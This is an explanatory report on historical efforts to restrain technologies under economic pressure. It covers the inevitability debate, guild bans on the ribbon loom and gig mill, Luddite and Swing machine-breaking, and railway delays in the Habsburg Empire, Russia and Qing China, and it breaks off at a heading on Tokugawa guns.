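# Historical attempts to slow a technology against economic pressure, and whether they worked

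## What counts as slowing a technology, and how to judge success

Technological restraint is a deliberate decision not to develop or use a feasible and attractive technology, or to do so more slowly. Governments have imposed it through bans and licences. Scientists have sometimes agreed on it among themselves, and workers and campaigners have tried to force it on others through petitions, lawsuits and sabotage. Their targets have included cloth-making machines, railways, supersonic airliners, nuclear power stations, genetically modified crops and, recently, artificial intelligence. Each promised somebody large profits or faster growth, and writers on technology disagree about whether anyone can resist that kind of pressure for long.

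### The dispute over inevitability

On one view, a useful technology will arrive sooner or later whatever anyone decides. The best-known version of this idea is the Technological Completion Conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) named in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that humanity will eventually acquire "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", so long as scientific and technological work does "not effectively cease". If funders neglect a line of research, the reasoning goes, later researchers will reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding will make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds.

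Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false, either because some possible technology stays too hard however long people work on it, or because people never develop something they could have developed. It also sets no dates, since funding decisions can bring a capability forward or push it back. And having a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. A government could delay a technology for a century, or a society could know how to build something and never deploy it, without contradicting Bostrom.

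Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go much further. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, and they hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, so a ban only causes delay. They point to inventions that several people made independently, such as the aluminium smelting process that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each found in 1886. They also cite the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both developed irrigation, currency and monumental building despite more than 10,000 years of separation. These examples are decent evidence that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, but poor evidence about restraint, because nobody was trying to stop aluminium smelting.

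Barnett and his colleagues argue that societies were able to limit nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity did the same job at a similar price. They grant that human cloning is an apparent counterexample, but say that the restraint has lasted only about a generation and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that this argument can't be proved wrong, because its defenders can call a technology decisive if people build it and not decisive if they don't. His objection is partly fair. Barnett and his colleagues do name a testable condition, a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, but anyone testing it would have to estimate the advantage before looking at what happened.

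The opposing camp predates this exchange. In Wired in 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed "relinquishment" of the most dangerous parts of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which meant giving up their development by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, but he saw why it might not apply. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale. Inspectors would therefore have to examine commercial firms on an unprecedented scale, which would conflict with trade secrets and privacy.

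Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the restraint Joy considered necessary is already common. She notes that most things people could build have no value, and nobody builds them. Among valuable technologies, she lists a dozen or so fields where she guesses that concern about safety or ethics has made progress far slower than it could be, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and human genetic modification. Her most striking example is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, when the infection was killing some 500,000 people a year worldwide.

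Grace adds that economic forces are weaker than people think, even when nobody resists a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed a mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness at the time. The delay is a good argument against the idea that the market is all-powerful, but it isn't an example of restraint, because nobody had decided to hold penicillin back.

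The widest survey is the work of Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, who set it out in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Maas sorts the cases into delays and abandonments, and finds six causes of delay:

- Nobody saw the opportunity. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle of 1733.
- Investors were unsure of the law. English entrepreneurs left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.
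- Buyers preferred something else for cultural reasons.
- Rulers forbade the technology.
- Officials fought one another, as in India's nuclear weapons programme.
- Earlier technical choices had drawn money and attention elsewhere.

The abandonments include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, the Soviet internet forerunner OGAS, and French hovertrains. The motives included fear of risk, respect for treaties, cost and bureaucratic rivalry.

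In a forum comment, Maas put the list at about 160 candidate cases and said that many still needed much further analysis. That is enough to show that non-pursuit is not extremely rare, but we can't tell from the list how often restraint works, because nobody has a matching count of failed attempts and many of the entries are weapons, where the pressure came from military rivals rather than profit. The flying shuttle involved no decision to hold back.

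The two sides would disagree less if each stated its time scale. Grace complains that people treat a stop that cannot last forever as if it lasted no time at all. A thirty-year delay is compatible with Bostrom's conjecture and still matters a great deal to everyone who lives through it. The two sides would continue to disagree about whether strong economic pressure reliably makes delays trivially short, which only historical cases can settle.

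### Terms

Maas defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. Many historical attempts were meant only to gain time, so they better fit the broader definition at the head of this section, which includes going more slowly. A moratorium is a temporary stop, voluntary or legal, meant to end on a set date or when a condition is met. A ban is a legal prohibition with no planned end, and a phase-out is the scheduled withdrawal of a technology already in use. Maas also distinguishes between restraint that one actor chooses alone, restraint that several actors coordinate, and restraint that outsiders impose.

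Development means making a technology work, or work better, and deployment means putting it to use at scale. They respond differently to pressure. In *Differential Technology Development*, a survey of past attempts at control, Anders Sandberg observes that research and commercialisation are more sensitive to bans than the technologies themselves. Researchers mostly work in the open and depend on grants and reputation, and businesses avoid lawsuits. Bans are less of a deterrent to smugglers, who are already breaking the law.

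Economic pressure is the profit, revenue, growth or competitive position that actors give up by holding back. It matters who would receive that gain. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) reports economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in American business after the Second World War captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation, which is the value an innovation creates beyond what it costs to provide. At that average rate, the people who introduce an innovation worth $1 billion to society keep about $22 million. The share varies by industry. Drug companies with strong patents can keep a large part of the gain, while almost all the gain from better weather forecasting goes to people other than the forecaster.

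A country may therefore give up a great deal when it blocks a technology that no single firm fights hard to save. It can also give up little by blocking a product that a company fights hard for, if the profits would come mainly from rivals' sales. Those rivals often fund the campaign against the product. Lobbying by the dairy industry, for example, was a major reason for Canada's long ban on margarine.

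In this report, a substitute is another technology that meets the same need without the disputed harm. A chokepoint is a scarce input, site or supplier through which someone can monitor or stop a technology. A veto point is a body or process, such as a court, legislature or referendum, that can block a decision.

### Five possible outcomes

Attempts at restraint end in one of five ways, or in some mixture of them. The examples below come from Sandberg.

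| Outcome | What happens to the technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | It develops and spreads much as it would have anyway | US export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which could not contain portable computer code |
| Delay | It arrives or spreads later than it would have | Canada's prohibition of margarine, which began in 1886 and ended in 1949 |
| Displacement | The activity moves to another place or another funder, or goes underground | The 1996 US bar on federal money for research that harms human embryos, after which private funders and state governments paid |
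| Confinement | It survives only in certain regions or niches | Genetically modified crops, which the European Union restricts and other regions grow |
| Lasting halt | It stops everywhere and has stayed stopped | Blinding laser weapons, which a United Nations protocol of 1995 prohibits |

The last row is the hardest to fill. Sandberg notes that interest in blinding lasers appears low, but that some states have developed dazzling weapons that may partly get round the protocol. None of the bans he surveyed was watertight.

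The label also depends on the date. An observer in 1940 would have had every reason to call Canada's margarine ban permanent.

### Tests of success

A restraint deserves credit for an outcome only if the technology was feasible. In 2000, Joy thought that molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost any product from atoms, were quite likely within twenty years, but nobody had built one by 2020. If governments had banned assemblers in 2000, the ban would look completely successful today even though it had accomplished nothing. The 1977 convention against military weather modification is a real example. Sandberg places it among the more successful bans, but the United States had gotten only limited and unreliable results from cloud seeding in the Vietnam War, and militarily useful weather control still does not exist.

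For a case to count, someone must also have stood to gain from the technology. Sandberg attributes the success of the bans on human reproductive cloning to very low demand. If he is right, we can learn little from them about technologies that many people want to buy.

Cause is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened to the technology without the restraint. The effect of a ban is the difference between use in that counterfactual and actual use. In an invented example, a government bans cargo airships before any firm has built one. Development would cost €400 million, and the firm behind the project hopes to sell 200 craft over ten years. The table gives two versions that exclude interest and differ only in the margin on each sale.

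| Invented figures | Weak economics | Strong economics |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | €400 million | €400 million |
| Margin per airship | €1.5 million | €3 million |
| Total margin on 200 airships | €300 million | €600 million |
| Profit or loss | €100 million loss | €200 million profit |
| Airships in use without the ban | 0 | 200 |
| Airships in use with the ban | 0 | 0 |
| Airships that the ban prevented | 0 | 200 |

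Ten years later, the sky is empty in both versions and campaigners can claim victory in either, but the ban made a difference only in the second. Whether a ban makes a difference can also change over time. If development costs in the weak version fell to €250 million after eight years, the project's expected profit would be €50 million, and the ban would start to hold it back.

Historians rarely have a firm's accounts, but they can look for orders that customers placed before the ban and for investors who pulled out before it or because of it. They can also look at what happened in neighbouring countries without a ban. If nobody built airships there either, for example, the economics are a more likely cause than the ban. Sometimes the restraint itself is doubtful. Popular histories describe an Ottoman ban on printing that lasted three centuries, but Sandberg finds little evidence of a comprehensive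 ban.

The last measure is duration, which is best given in years and judged against the economic pressure at the time. Holding back a product for ten years when several firms were ready to sell it is a stronger result than going fifty years without a product that nobody wanted.

A restraint can pass all of these tests and still be a mistake. If Grace is right about the strep A trials, the regulators slowed the vaccine very effectively and were wrong to slow it.

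### Two biases in the record

The evidence on restraint is skewed in two directions. Maas stresses that cases of restraint get lost. People remember dangerous weapons and failed arms treaties, but a machine that was proposed but never built leaves little or no record. When people do remember such a machine, they tend to assume that it would never have worked and that its backers would have raced ahead if they had seen a chance. For both reasons, Maas thinks his own list may be too short.

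The opposite error is to count commercial failures as restraint, and Maas's example of electric cars shows how easily this happens. He writes in the Verfassungsblog essay that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader found it far more plausible that batteries could not compete with the combustion engine until lithium-ion cells arrived, and pointed out that the average energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Another replied that the cultural and engineering causes were linked, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand-cranking.

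Economic historians had already tested the question with data the year before Maas's essay, and their results don't support either story well. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used a database of more than 36,000 American car models to explain which technology manufacturers chose. They found that the slow spread of electricity grids was a key influence. In a Scientific American article, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they add that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to what they could do, and averaged about 90 miles on a charge in the 1910s. Their simulations suggest that grids arriving 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, puts the market share of electric cars at 68 to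 79 percent if the grid had arrived twenty years earlier.

These figures come from a counterfactual model, so the exact shares deserve caution, but they weaken the case that the electric car was bound to fail. Nor do they support counting its failure as restraint, because no government, firm or movement in this account decided to hold it back. Manufacturers chose petrol while most homes lacked a decent electricity supply, and by the time the supply improved, the industry had committed to petrol.

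## Machine bans and machine-breaking in early industrial Europe

In early modern Europe, people sometimes decided to hold back a technology, and often put the decision in writing. A craft guild was an association of the masters of one trade in one town, with legal powers over who could practise the trade and how. Guilds persuaded town councils and monarchs to outlaw particular machines. Workers who could not get a law passed or enforced sometimes destroyed the machines themselves. Most of these machines made or finished cloth.

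### The ribbon loom

The ribbon loom, or engine loom, wove a dozen or more ribbons side by side, while an ordinary loom wove one at a time. According to an Italian book of 1636, the mayor of Danzig had the loom's inventor secretly strangled or drowned about fifty years earlier, but the story is best treated as rumour.

The bans on the ribbon loom are better documented. Karl Marx listed them in *Capital* (1867). Riots by ribbon weavers forced the council of Leiden to forbid the loom in the 1620s, and the Dutch States General restricted it in 1623 and 1639 before permitting it, with conditions, in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676. An imperial edict extended the ban to all of Germany in 1685, and Emperor Charles VI renewed it in 1719. Hamburg's senate had a loom burned in public. Saxony did not openly allow the machine until 1765. In London, where weavers had no such ban to rely on, they rioted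 for four days in 1675 and burned looms, complaining that one man could use them to do the work of nearly twenty. Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, calls this the first major recorded act of machine-breaking in Britain.

Basel lay outside the emperor's reach. Its weavers reconstructed a Dutch ribbon loom around 1670 and, according to the Historisches Museum Basel, gained an edge over their French competitors with it. Cottagers in the nearby countryside did the weaving. Later in the eighteenth century, the Prussian crown allowed all its ribbon-makers to set up the kind of loom common in Switzerland, and ordered the guilds to stop holding such work against journeymen and apprentices. The German bans therefore displaced the industry more than they delayed it. In Saxony the delay was at most eighty years, and probably less, since the renewal of the imperial ban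 suggests that some people were breaking it.

In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (2020), Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente argue that such bans collapse because of competition between towns, and that a large market alone is not enough. Suppose that a guild controls the only workshops within reach of its customers. A labour-saving machine would lower its members' earnings, and they lose few sales by blocking it, because their customers have nowhere else to go. If a nearby town then adopts the machine and can ship its goods in cheaply, the guild's members lose sales for as long as they hold out. Resistance no longer protects their income, so they stop funding it. With historical data on competition between towns, the model correctly predicts when England and China industrialised.

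A VoxEU column on earlier work by Desmet and Parente gives the example of Lille, where the textile trade relaxed its training rules in the late seventeenth century because rural weavers outside the guilds were undercutting it. The column also cites the west of England, where resistance to the scribbling machine, which prepared wool for spinning, ended in 1795 during a trade boom. That example is weaker because a boom also reduces resistance by giving displaced workers other jobs.

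German rulers eventually allowed the ribbon loom, as the theory predicts, but more slowly than it implies. The Prussian decree named Switzerland as its model. But Cologne had banned the loom about six years after Basel's weavers got it working, and the imperial edict followed nine years after Cologne's ban. The guilds first responded to competitors by seeking a ban that covered them too. Competition between towns can therefore produce a wider ban when a higher authority is willing to issue one. The imperial ban failed because the emperor had no power over Basel or the Dutch and depended on local rulers to enforce it everywhere else.

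The theory also does not explain why a ruler would help. *The Economics of Medieval and Early Modern Guilds* argues that guilds passed part of their extra profits to political elites, who granted and enforced their privileges in return. A ruler who supports a guild for this money will drop it once a new industry is likely to bring in more, which would explain Prussia's change of policy.

### William Lee's knitting frame

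Elizabeth I's refusal to patent a knitting machine, the most famous refusal of the period, may never have happened. According to the story, in 1589 the clergyman William Lee showed her a frame that knitted stockings, and she denied him a patent, saying the machine would make beggars of her poor subjects. The World Bank repeated the story in its *World Development Report* for 2019. *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, traces the queen's words to Gravenor Henson's history of the trade, published in 1831, 242 years after the supposed audience. Henson's informants were elderly stocking makers, one of whom had started his apprenticeship in 1711. Henson was also a trade union leader who wanted the government to protect hosiery workers, so a story about a queen who put knitters' jobs first suited his case.

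Little documentary evidence supports Henson's account. Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024) dates the first reference to Lee to a partnership agreement of June 1600, and finds no evidence that he was a vicar. The date 1589 seems to first appear in a book from 1677. Henson wrote that Lee died of a broken heart in Paris in 1610, but a French document from March 1615 lists him among Englishmen knitting stockings. If Henson was wrong about Lee's death, his version of the queen's words deserves little trust.

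Even if Elizabeth did refuse, she denied Lee a monopoly, and he remained free to use the machine. In Henson's own version of the speech, she says that the exclusive right to make stockings for the whole country was too important to give to one man, and Parliament was already angry about royal monopolies. The London Weavers' Company admitted Lee in 1609. By 1612 he was in Rouen, and after he left England some of his workmen are said to have come home with their frames. England had about 700 frames in 1669 and 8,000 or 9,000 by 1714.

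The frame was adopted slowly at first because hand knitters were still making finer stockings. Costume Historian reports that the first frame made about 8 stitches to the inch, whereas eight surviving stockings from the period have between 15 and 25.

### The statute against gig mills

Parliament banned the gig mill in 1551. This machine raises the nap of woollen cloth by turning a cylinder set with teasels (prickly seed heads), so that workers called shearmen can trim the surface smooth. Parliament did not repeal the statute until 1809.

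The Tudor law against gig mills did not keep them out of England for 258 years. Royal commissioners complained in 1640 that clothmakers were using them. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, records that similar machinery had been running in Gloucestershire for some time when a gig mill in Wiltshire set off riots in about 1802. Owners of the new machines also had a defence, because it was unclear whether these were the kind the law prohibited.

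Other Tudor cloth laws had the same trouble much sooner. Acts of 1555 and 1557 limited the number of looms a rural clothmaker could keep. Victoria County History's *Textile industries since 1550* (1959) reports that an informer went after several Wiltshire clothiers who had ignored the limit. The government could not risk the unemployment that enforcement would cause, so in 1576 it exempted Wiltshire, Gloucestershire and Somerset.

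The shearmen nevertheless treated the gig mill statute as their best weapon and petitioned Parliament to uphold it. Parliament suspended it in 1803 and then repealed it along with many other old cloth laws. Two years after the repeal, machine-breaking began on a scale England had not seen before.

### The Luddites

English crowds had attacked textile machines for decades. *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812* mentions the dismantling of James Hargreaves's first spinning jenny in 1767 and the wrecking of Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frames at Chorley in 1779. Neither attack kept spinning machines out of Lancashire.

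The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, an invented leader who signed their threatening letters. They first appeared in Nottinghamshire in 1811, during a slump in trade, and broke improved versions of Lee's knitting frame there. Most of them had worked on such frames all their lives. They objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people without an apprenticeship, and sold cheap stockings sewn from pieces of wide knitted cloth. In March 1811, after troops had broken up a meeting of knitters in Nottingham, a crowd smashed about sixty frames in the nearby village of Arnold. Griffin explains that most of the early attacks in the Midlands were meant to force concessions from employers, a method the historian Eric Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot".

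The movement reached Yorkshire in 1812. Shearmen there objected to the machines themselves, and attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that replaced them. In April they assaulted Rawfolds Mill, where defenders fatally wounded two of them, and later that month gunmen killed a mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire, a crowd burned down a power-loom mill at Westhoughton.

The government sent about 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in Portugal in 1808, as Hobsbawm pointed out. Ministers also introduced a bill on 14 February 1812 to make breaking a stocking or lace frame a capital crime. The previous penalty, set in 1788, was seven to fourteen years in a penal colony. Lord Byron gave his first speech in the House of Lords against the bill, but it passed easily and became law on 20 March as the Frame-Breaking Act. Judges seem never to have based a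 death sentence on it, because older laws gave them all the power they needed. A special court at York sent seventeen men to the gallows in January 1813, three of them for Horsfall's murder.

The Luddites gained very little. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised their rates for a time. The knitters, organised chiefly by Henson, also asked for a law against the worst practices in the trade. The House of Commons passed a bill in 1812, but the Lords rejected it. Yorkshire figures in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) suggest that the violence did little to slow the machines. Between 1806 and 1817, the number of gig mills reportedly rose from 5 to 72, and mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462. By then more than a thousand of the county's 3,378 shearmen had no work. After Luddites destroyed some fifty lace machines at John Heathcoat's Loughborough factory in 1816,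 he moved the business to Devon. Loughborough lost the jobs, and the machine continued to spread.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers may have done better. They could earn up to half their winter income from threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, by hand. Andrew Meikle's threshing machine of 1786 raised output per worker about fivefold with horses and tenfold with water power. In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent and spread across 45 counties, often after threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

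Historians had also blamed bad harvests, poor relief and the enclosure of common land, so it was unclear how much the machines mattered. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) mapped the machines using farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 percent of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent of parishes with one. After allowing for population and other differences, they found that each additional recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 per parish.

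That comparison could mislead, since farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, as a factor that should affect purchases but have no other connection with riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay parishes were no more or less riotous than others before 1830, and had similar poor relief and population density.

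A parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives an estimate of about 6.4 additional riots per machine.

The figure is too large to take literally because the advertisements missed many machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those, or 11 percent, had appeared in the advertisements. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, there were about nine real machines for each recorded one, and the effect per real machine falls to roughly 0.7 riots, which is still large. The simple association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work, as in more distant parishes.

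Caprettini and Voth's newspaper data end in July 1830, so they cannot show whether the riots stopped the machines. Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and judged the labourers' revolt the most effective machine-breaking of the century. Some farmers had dismantled their own machines to avoid an attack. Magistrates at North Walsham in Norfolk publicly advised owners to stop using them, and the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked magistrates for giving such advice. The labourers succeeded even though the courts were not lenient, passing 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out 19. Steam threshing became common in the 1840s and 1850s, so the delay was perhaps ten to twenty years in the southern and eastern counties, though machines survived in some places throughout.

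The riots may not fully explain why farmers gave up threshing machines, because many had little to lose by doing so. Labour was cheap and plentiful in the rural south, and a farmer who dismissed his threshers often had to support them through local poor-relief taxes. The radical journalist William Cobbett wrote in 1831 that threshing machines were "by no means a profitable concern". Around 1850, an Oxfordshire farmer still had so many surplus labourers that he had them dig with spades instead of ploughing. Yorkshire's mill owners stood to gain much more from their shearing frames, and they kept installing them under armed guard.

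### Why French authorities gave way more often

On 14 July 1789, while Parisians stormed the Bastille, workers in Rouen demolished spinning machines in a cotton factory. Carders in Lille, spinners in Troyes and cutlery workers in Saint-Étienne took similar action over the next few years. In *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (2005), Jeff Horn argues that these attacks mattered more than the Luddites' because they came during a revolution. French officials had reason to fear that punishing machine-breakers would provoke a wider uprising, and manufacturers had reason to doubt that anyone would protect their investments. Britain's rulers faced no comparable threat, so they could send in troops and hang machine-breakers without putting the state at risk.

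Horn later extended the argument in a book. *The Path Not Taken (2012)*, a review of that book, summarises his view that worker resistance drew the French state into industry and set the country on a different route to industrialisation. The review also credits him with showing that the Revolution benefited French economic development overall, so he does not present the slower adoption of machines as simply a loss.

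It is harder to say how much of the French delay came from fear. The encyclopedia entry *Machine Breaking* notes that historians attribute the attacks after 1789 more to general revolutionary excitement than to hatred of machines, and that French Luddism peaked only after 1815, when machinery arrived in the woollen towns of the south. The economic historian Robert Allen has pointed instead to wages, which were lower in France than in Britain, so a spinning machine that paid for itself quickly in Lancashire could lose money in Normandy. Some French manufacturers would have waited even if no one had threatened their machines.

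## Rulers who blocked railways, factories and guns

French officials often gave way to machine-breakers because they feared another uprising. Francis I, who ruled the Habsburg Empire from 1792 to 1835, drew a different lesson from the French Revolution and tried to prevent a large class of factory workers from forming. Historians have argued that Nicholas I of Russia, the Qing court in China and the shoguns of Japan similarly held back a technology to protect their own power. But these governments also had more ordinary reasons for caution, mostly financial, and the Japanese did not give up guns in the way the popular story claims.

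### The Habsburg Empire under Francis I

In 1802 Francis's government banned new factories in Vienna, and it restricted imports of new machinery until 1811. The historian Herman Freudenberger found that high officials expected factories to create a proletariat that would spread revolutionary ideas, and that they wanted to keep the population on the land. Acemoglu and Robinson quote him in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2000) to support their theory that rulers block innovation when they expect to lose power as a result.

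The Vienna ban also had practical reasons, as the capital was crowded and food and firewood were expensive. It did not stop anyone from building elsewhere. Around the same time, the English engineer John Thornton set up a large mechanised cotton mill at Pottendorf, some 30 kilometres to the south.

Francis also refused to allow a steam railway, "lest revolution might come into the country". He did allow a horse-drawn line between Budweis in Bohemia and Linz on the Danube, which the engineer Franz Anton von Gerstner began and which opened in stages between 1827 and 1832. The banker Salomon Rothschild had been considering a steam line north from Vienna since about 1829, and got permission in 1836, the year after Francis died. The first section opened in 1837, a year before Prussia had a steam line. Francis therefore delayed steam railways by six or seven years at most, and possibly less, since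 many investors would have waited to see how the Liverpool and Manchester Railway did after it opened in 1830.

Acemoglu and Robinson say that the government, under the chief minister Metternich, kept to the old policies after 1835 and that the revolution of 1848 ended the deadlock. Rothschild's permit and the government's decision in 1841 to build main lines itself are hard to reconcile with this account. The evidence that 1848 was an economic turning point is also weak. If fear at court had been the main obstacle, growth should have sped up once the old regime fell, but the economic historian Cvrcek notes that earlier studies by Komlos, Good and Rudolph found no discernible effect of the revolution on the empire's development. Freudenberger complained in *Lost Momentum* (2003) that historians judge the Austrian economy of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries by what happened to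 the empire later.

Prussia makes the political explanation even harder to accept. Wegner (2014) points out in *Defensive Modernization* that Prussia also had no constitution before 1848 and that its nobles kept similar privileges, yet the two economies developed differently. A historian whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite describes the Prussian authorities as "notably suspicious of the railways at the outset". If both governments distrusted railways, that distrust can't explain much of the early difference between them.

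### Russia under Nicholas I

Gerstner went to Russia in 1834, and in January 1835 he proposed to Nicholas I a railway network joining St Petersburg, Moscow, Nizhny Novgorod and Kazan, with a branch to a southern port. *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role* (Kolpakov, 2021) lists Gerstner's terms: the sole right to build railways anywhere in the empire for twenty years, free state land, control over routes and fares, and permanent ownership of the lines. A government committee rejected these terms.

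Russia's finance minister, Count Egor Kankrin, was one of the main critics of railways. He doubted that they could carry goods cheaply enough to make a profit. He also expected peasants who earned money by carting to lose that income and become restless, and he worried that locomotives would consume the forests. He added that moving an army would take a huge number of wagons that nobody would need in peacetime. Other officials argued that the country already had long waterways and, with one harvest a year, needed cheap transport more than fast transport.

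The treasury could not afford a big financial risk. Russia had borrowed 42 million guilders abroad after going to war with Turkey in 1828, and 40 million more because of the Polish uprising of 1831. The treasury's debt to a state bank also grew from 19.2 million roubles in 1826 to 54 million in 1833.

Kankrin did have a political objection to railways. Acemoglu and Robinson quote him as saying that they encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our ...". Russia built at least three lines in Nicholas's reign, and the tsar was their most powerful supporter. Acemoglu and Robinson say it built only one, and they use Kankrin's remark to argue that the regime blocked railways until the Crimean War.

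In 1836 Nicholas let Gerstner build a short line from St Petersburg to the palaces at Tsarskoe Selo and Pavlovsk, which opened the next year. In 1839 he sent two engineers to study American railways. They favoured a line between St Petersburg and Moscow, but a large majority of the ministers rejected it as impossible and unwise. Nicholas overruled them on 1 February 1842 and ordered the state to pay for it. The line was about 400 miles long and opened in 1851. Richard Haywood, in his history of the project, argues that Nicholas's Russia was more open to modernisation than its reputation suggests, according to The Worthy House's review, *Russia Enters the Railway Age* (2025).

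Nefedov (2021), in *On the formation of the phenomenon of the economic lag of Russia*, tested the idea that the nobility's opposition held back Russian industry and found no support for it. He blames the ministers, who compared railways with the waterways of the day and failed to see how far the cost of rail transport might fall. They also kept private investors out, because they wanted to save the capital in state banks for great-power politics and because speculation in England had ruined many railway companies. Nefedov thinks they could have followed France, where the state controlled private investment.

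The ministers argued mostly about cost. They had little reason to hide a fear of revolution from an autocrat who shared it, so their arguments are decent evidence that cost worried them most.

By the end of Nicholas I's reign in 1855, Russia had 980 versts (about 1,045 kilometres) of railway, roughly 1.5 percent of the world total. No line ran south of Moscow when British and French troops landed in Crimea in 1854, so the Russian army had to supply Sevastopol by cart. The British meanwhile built a small railway from the harbour at Balaklava to their siege lines.

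Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, brought in foreign money. In 1857 his government gave a new company the right to build about 4,000 versts of railway, but the company ran short of funds and finished less than half. Most of the rapid building came in the later 1860s. The government had changed its policy within two years of the defeat, but capital remained short for about another decade.

### The delay in years

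The table gives rounded lengths of railway open in each country, from B. R. Mitchell's historical statistics. The German figures cover all the states that later formed the empire, including Prussia, the largest.

| Kilometres of railway | 1840 | 1850 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,400 | 9,800 | 14,600 |
| German states | 500 | 5,900 | 11,100 |
| Habsburg Empire | 100 | 1,600 | 4,500 |
| Russia | 30 | 500 | 1,600 |

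In 1860 Russia had less railway than Britain had in 1840, so it was more than twenty years behind Britain. It was ten to twenty years behind the German states. These comparisons understate the gap, because Russia was so large that the same length of track served a much smaller share of the country. By 1870 Russia had about 10,700 kilometres of railway and was roughly ten years behind the German states.

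The Habsburg figures count against the political explanation. The empire was less than ten years behind the German states in railways in 1850, but more than ten years behind by 1860. The gap widened after Francis died, Metternich fell and the government came to favour railways. Lack of money is a likelier cause for that decade, since the state was so short of it that in 1855 it began selling its own lines to private investors.

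None of these gaps was due to restraint alone. Russia was poorer than Britain and had fewer engineers, so it would have built railways later under any ruler. In the Habsburg Empire, Francis's refusal can explain at most six or seven years of the delay. The Russian ministers' resistance delayed their line about as long, from Gerstner's proposal in 1835 to the tsar's decision in 1842, if the treasury could have paid for it in 1835.

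### The Woosung railway

China's first working railway opened in 1876 without the government's permission. The British trading firm Jardine, Matheson & Co. had acquired land between Shanghai and the port of Woosung for what it presented as an ordinary road, then laid nine miles of light track on it. After negotiations with British diplomats, the Qing government agreed to buy the line for 285,000 taels of silver. Trains stopped in October 1877, after about sixteen months, and the governor-general, Shen Baozhen, had the railway taken apart and shipped to Taiwan.

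Shen was a reformer who had run a modern naval dockyard at Fuzhou, so simple hostility to machines probably doesn't explain the removal. Bodies and Structures 2.0's *China's First Railroads* attributes it largely to worries about the railway's political and economic effects, and to the throne never having given informed consent. A foreign company had built the line by deception, and any government might object to that. Officials feared that railways would carry foreign troops and merchants inland and put boatmen and carters out of work.

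Those reasons better explain why the Qing took the line from its British owners than why nobody used it again. Shen had sent the materials to Taiwan for rebuilding, but they rusted there. *Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway* (2015) argues that the final cause was the government's inability to raise money for capital-intensive projects. Government revenue was very small for the size of the economy, partly because the court feared rural unrest and was reluctant to raise taxes.

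A coal mine in northern China opened a short railway in 1881, but by 1895 the country still had fewer than 500 kilometres of line. Britain and the German states had reached that length by about 1840, some 55 years earlier. After Japan defeated China in 1895, foreign lenders financed most of the main lines that followed, and by 1911 the country had about 9,000 kilometres.

Delay may have harmed China less than these figures suggest. Railways lowered transport costs by less than their promoters had promised, partly because no one built local roads to connect stations with rural markets. China also imported most of its rails and locomotives, so the lines did little for Chinese industry. Investors in the 1870s who doubted that a Chinese railway would be profitable may have been right.

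### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

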